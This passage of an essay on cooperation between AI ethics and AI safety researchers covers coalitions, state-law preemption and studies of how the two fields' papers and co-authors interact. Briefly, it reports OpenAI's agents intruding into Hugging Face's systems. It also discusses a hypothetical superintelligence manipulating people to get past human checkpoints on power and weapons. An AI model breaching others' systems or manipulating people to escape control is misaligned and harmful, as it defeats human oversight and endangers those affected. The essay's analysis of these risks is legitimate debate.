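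The text would suit a scholar who worries about being misquoted. Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI would not be normal, but a few lines later they say they do not expect a laboratory to build it, so anyone who checks the first statement can find the second nearby. Signatories of the Declaration have no such protection unless they write their own notes. But Kapoor and colleagues say nothing about discrimination, surveillance or pay, and a handful of researchers cannot frighten lawmakers as Weingarten's coalition might.

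### The fight over state laws

Ethics and safety groups have also found themselves on the same side in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision threatened Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as any state law on catastrophic risks. Amba Kak of AI Now testified against it, and safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against it. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The dispute resumed that winter, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and it continued into 2026.

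The terms were unusually easy for ethics groups because nobody had to mention extinction or hide their concern about it. The campaign group Demand Progress had organised a letter against the provision. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, which has investigated police use of facial recognition. The signatories argued that companies would escape responsibility for algorithms that did foreseeable harm.

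By opposing the bill, ethics and safety groups also avoided having to choose which systems to audit, a choice that could wreck a joint law on audits. As long as states keep their powers, one can regulate hiring software while another regulates the largest models, as New York has done. The groups would face that choice if Congress offered to replace the state laws with a single federal one. The Declaration would be little help then. It opposes exempting AI companies from regulatory oversight, but a weak federal law that overrode strict state laws would still provide some oversight.

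Demand Progress goes further than its letter did. Its AI policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, took part in the New Orleans meeting, and according to his participant biography, the organisation believes that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reasons. Groups that signed the letter could reject that view and still want the states to keep their laws.

### The offer in reverse

Safety advocates have usually asked ethics scholars to make room for future risks. After the extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, made an offer in the other direction. They are AI researchers in Montreal and at Google rather than ethics scholars, but an ethics scholar could make the same offer. They want people to concentrate on present harms and stop calling extinction a global priority, and they argue that this would reduce the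 risk of extinction too. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment.
2. AI cannot do any of these by itself at present. It depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and it does not control weapons of mass destruction.
3. That could change only if people built a fully automated economy, handed over the weapons or greatly expanded AI's infrastructure. Each of these steps would be a checkpoint at which they could stop.
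4. Work on today's problems helps to guard the checkpoints. Keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, for instance, prevents accidents with unreliable software now and would deny the weapons to a superintelligence later.

They consider the objection that a superintelligence could get round the checkpoints by manipulating people into building power plants or firing weapons for it. They answer that the best defence is to deal with existing manipulation, by teaching people about AI and developing tools against scams and false information, much as companies train staff to recognise phishing emails.

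This works well for future dangers that are larger versions of present ones. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines protects a pensioner from fraud today and might make it harder for a more capable system to recruit helpers. It is less convincing for abilities that have no harmless early version or that people notice too late. Checkpoints are also useful only if somebody is watching them, and OpenAI did not realise that the intruders in Hugging Face's systems were its own agents until after Hugging Face had detected them.

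Richards and colleagues also write that giving priority to extinction may make it harder to reduce known harms, but "The converse is not true." One of their own examples, limits on open-source models, suggests otherwise. They acknowledge that such limits might help to prevent an AI that nobody can control. If so, a campaign for open models on grounds of transparency could make such an AI harder to prevent. A safety advocate who accepted their offer would have to give up some measures that present harms do not justify.

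Their terms are friendlier than this might suggest. They want some research on extinction to continue, and they believe most people who raise the alarm are sincere. They also criticise many in AI ethics for seeming to dismiss progress in AI altogether. A safety advocate could join them in supporting rules on manipulation and nuclear weapons while campaigning about superintelligence elsewhere, so both sides could keep their distance.

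### Credit and control of the message

A scholar who cooperates at a distance can get a law she wants without giving up her independence. The Declaration leaves Whittaker free to mock the next statement about extinction. But after signing, she has little say over what happens to the coalition's text, while the organisation that convened the coalition has a great deal.

The Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", in the same month as the Declaration, according to Dawn. The Declaration's website invites visitors to join a mailing list through the campaign's site. The institute also gave the press the list of signatories, which wrongly included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Only the separate AFL-CIO Tech Institute had signed, and Nguyen's article had to be corrected. An individual scholar whom a newspaper wrongly describes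 as fearing superintelligence may find it harder to get a quick correction than a large federation would.

Safety advocates probably gain more from the coalition's popularity than ethics scholars do, because other people's worries about work and children can win more support for a ban on superintelligence than fear of extinction would. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters for the institute, 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until somebody had proved it safe, nearly as many as the 72% who wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm. But people often support proposals they seldom think about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its possible concerns about AI, after lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports this finding and describes the wider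 discontent with AI companies as a new opportunity for safety advocates.

A scholar could get more control by helping to choose the words, but then she would no longer be cooperating at much of a distance. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later alliance of more than 50 organisations, plans to coordinate policy and develop campaign messages. One of the Future of Life Institute's founders helped to start it. Its steering committee consists of the institute, the Montreal research centre Mila, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact, none of which is chiefly a fairness or accountability group. Even helping to choose the words may not be enough, since staff of the ACLU and EPIC took part in New Orleans and the Declaration still has no clause on discrimination. An ethics group could make such a clause a condition of signing the next text. If it signs without one and later withdraws, people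 who joined the mailing list because they trusted its name will still be on the list.

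## How common each answer is in published research

Gebru, Whittaker and Mitchell have answered in public, but their answers don't show how most of their colleagues respond. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea. Two analyse thousands of published papers, and the third questions researchers directly.

### Scoring a paper's attitude

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, split almost equally between AI ethics and AI safety. Some of the safety papers came from a list of 35 sources that includes OpenAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Kasirzadeh, the philosopher behind the accumulative hypothesis, also wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* with Gyevnár. Both want the fields to work together more, so they had some reason to hope for signs of cooperation.

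A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, from 1 for a paper that never mentions the other field as a field to 4 for one that is mainly about it. *Integration* is how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together, from 1 for a paper that treats the other field only as an opponent to 4 for one that builds a joint method or policy. Sharing a topic does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback, which safety researchers also study, scores 1 on that scale unless it discusses the safety field itself.

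Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes. The hospital program that sorts emergency patients can illustrate them. Imagine four ethics papers about it:

- *Disengagement* (low on both scales). The paper measures how often the program underrates women's chest pain and says nothing about safety research.
- *Radical confrontation* (high engagement, low integration). The paper argues that safety researchers' talk of superintelligence distracts hospitals from such errors.
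- *Compartmentalized coexistence* (low engagement, high integration). The paper treats biased sorting and hackers' misuse of the underlying model as connected dangers, but ignores the arguments between the two fields.
- *Critical bridging* (high on both). The paper examines safety researchers' arguments, rejects some of them, and uses the others to design an audit that looks for both dangers.

Bridging resembles reciprocation and confrontation resembles refusal, but no mode matches pragmatic distance. A scholar can support an audit law alongside safety advocates and still write papers attacking their premises. The reply to the pause letter would probably count as confrontation even though it agrees with the letter on some points.

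The scores are fairly rough. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had not initially called disengaged and 100 that it had. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

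If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.38 means agreement on 69% of papers and 0.62 means 81% (0.5 + 0.62 × 0.5). The higher figures partly reflect the model's ability to produce arguments for its scores. The lower figures, which are unimpressive, are better evidence of how clearly two readers can tell the modes apart independently.

### Mostly silence

The table shows the results for the papers whose full text was available, which was all but 19.

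| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | About 1,690 (96.0%) | About 1,680 (94.8%) |
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged from the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, by Raji and colleagues, is one that does, arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do. Safety papers were nearly twice as likely as ethics papers to bridge the two fields. Both differences are statistically significant, and they fit safety advocates' view of themselves as the side making the offers. But safety researchers already have most of the money, so they also have less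 reason to attack.

Among the ethics papers, confrontation is the most common of the three rare modes, but its lead over bridging, 26 papers to 21, is weak evidence that ethics scholars are hostile. The scores are rough, and three of the confrontational papers could easily belong under bridging, which would put bridging ahead by 24 to 23. Even with perfect scores, chance would produce a gap of five or more papers between two equally common modes more than half the time.

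Coexisting papers hardly discuss the other field's positions, so they are not really answers to it. Counting them with the bridging papers would widen the gap, to 45 friendly papers against 26 hostile ones. All 71 papers together make up only 4% of the ethics papers, so the typical ethics paper gives no answer, hostile or cooperative.

Three-quarters of AI ethics papers never mention safety research. Of those that do, 5.5% confront it, 4.8% try to bridge the two fields, and more than four in five count as disengaged because they discuss it so little. Safety papers mention ethics more often (40%), but rarely go further than a mention.

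The model may have missed some papers that belong in the rarer modes, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked only 100 of the roughly 3,370 it left in disengagement. Even if the model had made no mistakes in those 100, the usual margin of error would allow for mistakes in up to 3% of the rest. That is about 100 papers, a lot compared with the 163 in the three rarer modes, though reclassifying them would still leave disengagement above 90%.

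Weak evidence suggests that the fields are coming together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the papers' wording, and found that the two fields have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. This could mean that safety researchers have taken up ethics scholars' subjects or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit, that more people now write with the same chatbots.

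### What the rarer papers discuss

Both confrontational and bridging papers often deal with whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning and *reward modelling*, in which developers train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, each came up in 25% to 38% of these papers, compared with about 10% of disengaged ones. In bridging papers, scholars use safety researchers' methods to study which values a system should learn, while in confrontational papers they doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the 91 confrontational or bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, but a fifth of disengaged papers did.

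Between 42% and 50% of papers in each of the three rarer modes named discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But only 18% to 25% offered ways to measure or reduce unfair outcomes, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. A critic who suspects that safety advocates care about present harms only as a means to other ends might at first conclude that they talk about bias but leave the work of measuring or reducing it to others.

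The figures do not support that conclusion. They combine papers from both fields, and ethics scholars wrote most of the confrontational papers, where discrimination came up most often. A paper about the relation between two fields is also unlikely to contain a new measure of fairness, whoever writes it. None of these differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so they may be due to chance.

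The results on public oversight, which includes audits and incident reporting, are more useful to anyone planning a joint campaign. Of the 38 safety papers that bridge, 13 discuss it, as do 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront, but only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that bridge. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a scholar who rejects safety advocates' premises may still care about the same laws, perhaps more than a friendlier colleague does. Stix and Maas relied on something like this in their proposal.

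A language model also recorded what position each of the 163 papers took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and only about 17 were rejections. The number of rejections looks too low, because the model was instructed to record one whenever a paper called a risk overstated or a distraction, and 32 of these papers supposedly reject the other field's framing outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this part of the model's work against a human reading, so it is not good evidence that the two fields agree about nearly everything.

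### Who writes with whom

Researchers can ignore another field in their arguments and still work with people from it, so Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied joint authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329. They classified a paper as safety if all its matching keywords came from their safety list, as ethics if they all came from their ethics list, and as mixed if it matched both lists, as 609 papers (9.5%) did. They classified each author the same way, by the keywords in all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written together. They left out anyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people in the network.

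They then measured *homophily*, the tendency to work with one's own kind, as the share of links that join two people from the same group, which was 83.1%. Safety authors kept 73.5% of their links within safety, and ethics authors 68.2% within ethics. The overall figure is higher than both because each link between the fields lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the whole network. These figures imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. The preference is strong, since only about half the links would stay within a field if authors chose partners without regard to field.

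However, these figures are consistent only if every link joins authors classed as either safety or ethics, and 2,328 of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning they had used keywords from both lists. The calculation therefore seems to have left the mixed authors out or assigned them to one side. Leaving out more than half of the network would probably exaggerate the division. But an author could count as mixed without ever having connected the two subjects, for example by writing one paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules and another on detecting hate speech.

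In one study, 9.5% of papers were mixed, while in the other only 1.7% were bridging. The figures differ because a paper is mixed if it uses words from both fields, but it has to discuss the other field's arguments to count as bridging.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connections between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the same 1% still lay on about 53% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the quarrel between the fields and arises because a few researchers have many co-authors.

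Their comparison of distances needs a similar correction. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of authors were within five steps in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close. By this measure, ethics scholars are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The ethics side looks more like a number of small groups, many of them unconnected to one another, than a single camp.

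### What researchers say holds them back

Neither count of papers explains why someone doesn't write about the other field or with its members. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) investigated the related question of why so few people who study AI's dangers do experiments, interviews or fieldwork with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The survey included 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI's effects on people and society, 25 in law and policy, and 10 in philosophy.

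The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Worries about careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee lost the grant for a planned study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines, but one philosopher said in an interview that it was hard even to find the right people in the other field.

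Although these were obstacles to a kind of research rather than to an alliance, they help explain why a fairness researcher with no opinion about longtermism might still never write with a safety researcher. She may be short of time, know nobody in safety, and have a supervisor who sees no point in collaborating.

The participants in Bo and colleagues' study also rated biased decisions and human extinction as greater risks than the loss of programming skills or the decline of smaller languages, and their ratings did not differ significantly by discipline. This agreement may not extend to both fields as a whole, since that would make much of their quarrel hard to explain. People who attend a conference on "safe and ethical AI" have mostly accepted that the two subjects belong together, and those who refuse common cause are likely to stay away.

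Some people in this willing group still complained. A policy researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee said the attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year". So scholars can accept the idea of a common association and still think one side dominates it.

### What the counts leave out

These figures count papers rather than people, so one critic could have written several of the 26 confrontational papers. A scholar who has written forty papers on fairness and one attack on longtermism would add forty to the disengaged column, but colleagues would probably remember her for the attack. Scholars may also hold opinions they never publish. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic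 risks. The survey did not treat ethics scholars as a separate group, but it shows how common a concern can be among people who may seldom write about it.

"Disengagement" is also a misleading name for some of the model's results, because it suggests a decision to stay away. A paper on skin-cancer software has no reason to discuss superintelligence. It would get the same score whether its authors were glad to work with safety researchers, disliked them, or had never thought about them.

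Much of the dispute also took place outside research papers, in magazines, podcasts, newsletters and online posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that the papers they reviewed may not capture what happens on social media and the safety forums. Conference and journal papers may well make the two communities look calmer than they are, because reviewers tend to object to insults. A count of papers would also leave out cooperative answers to safety advocates, such as Whittaker's signature on the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Mitchell's place on the council of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

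None of these studies recorded whether anyone had made an offer, which is their most serious gap. Suppose safety advocates approach 40 out of 1,000 ethics scholars, and 25 accept while 15 refuse. Someone who counted all 1,000 would find 2.5% cooperating, 1.5% refusing and 96% silent, much like the results for ethics papers. Someone who asked only the 40 would find that most accepted. If 15 had accepted and 25 had refused, the percentages for all 1,000 would hardly change, but most of the 40 would have refused.

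To find out which is closer to the truth, a researcher would have to start from the offers. The organisers of the New Orleans meeting and the association's conferences presumably know whom they invited and who declined. With the organisers' permission, the researcher could ask everyone invited, including those who never replied, what they understood the offer to be, how they responded and why.
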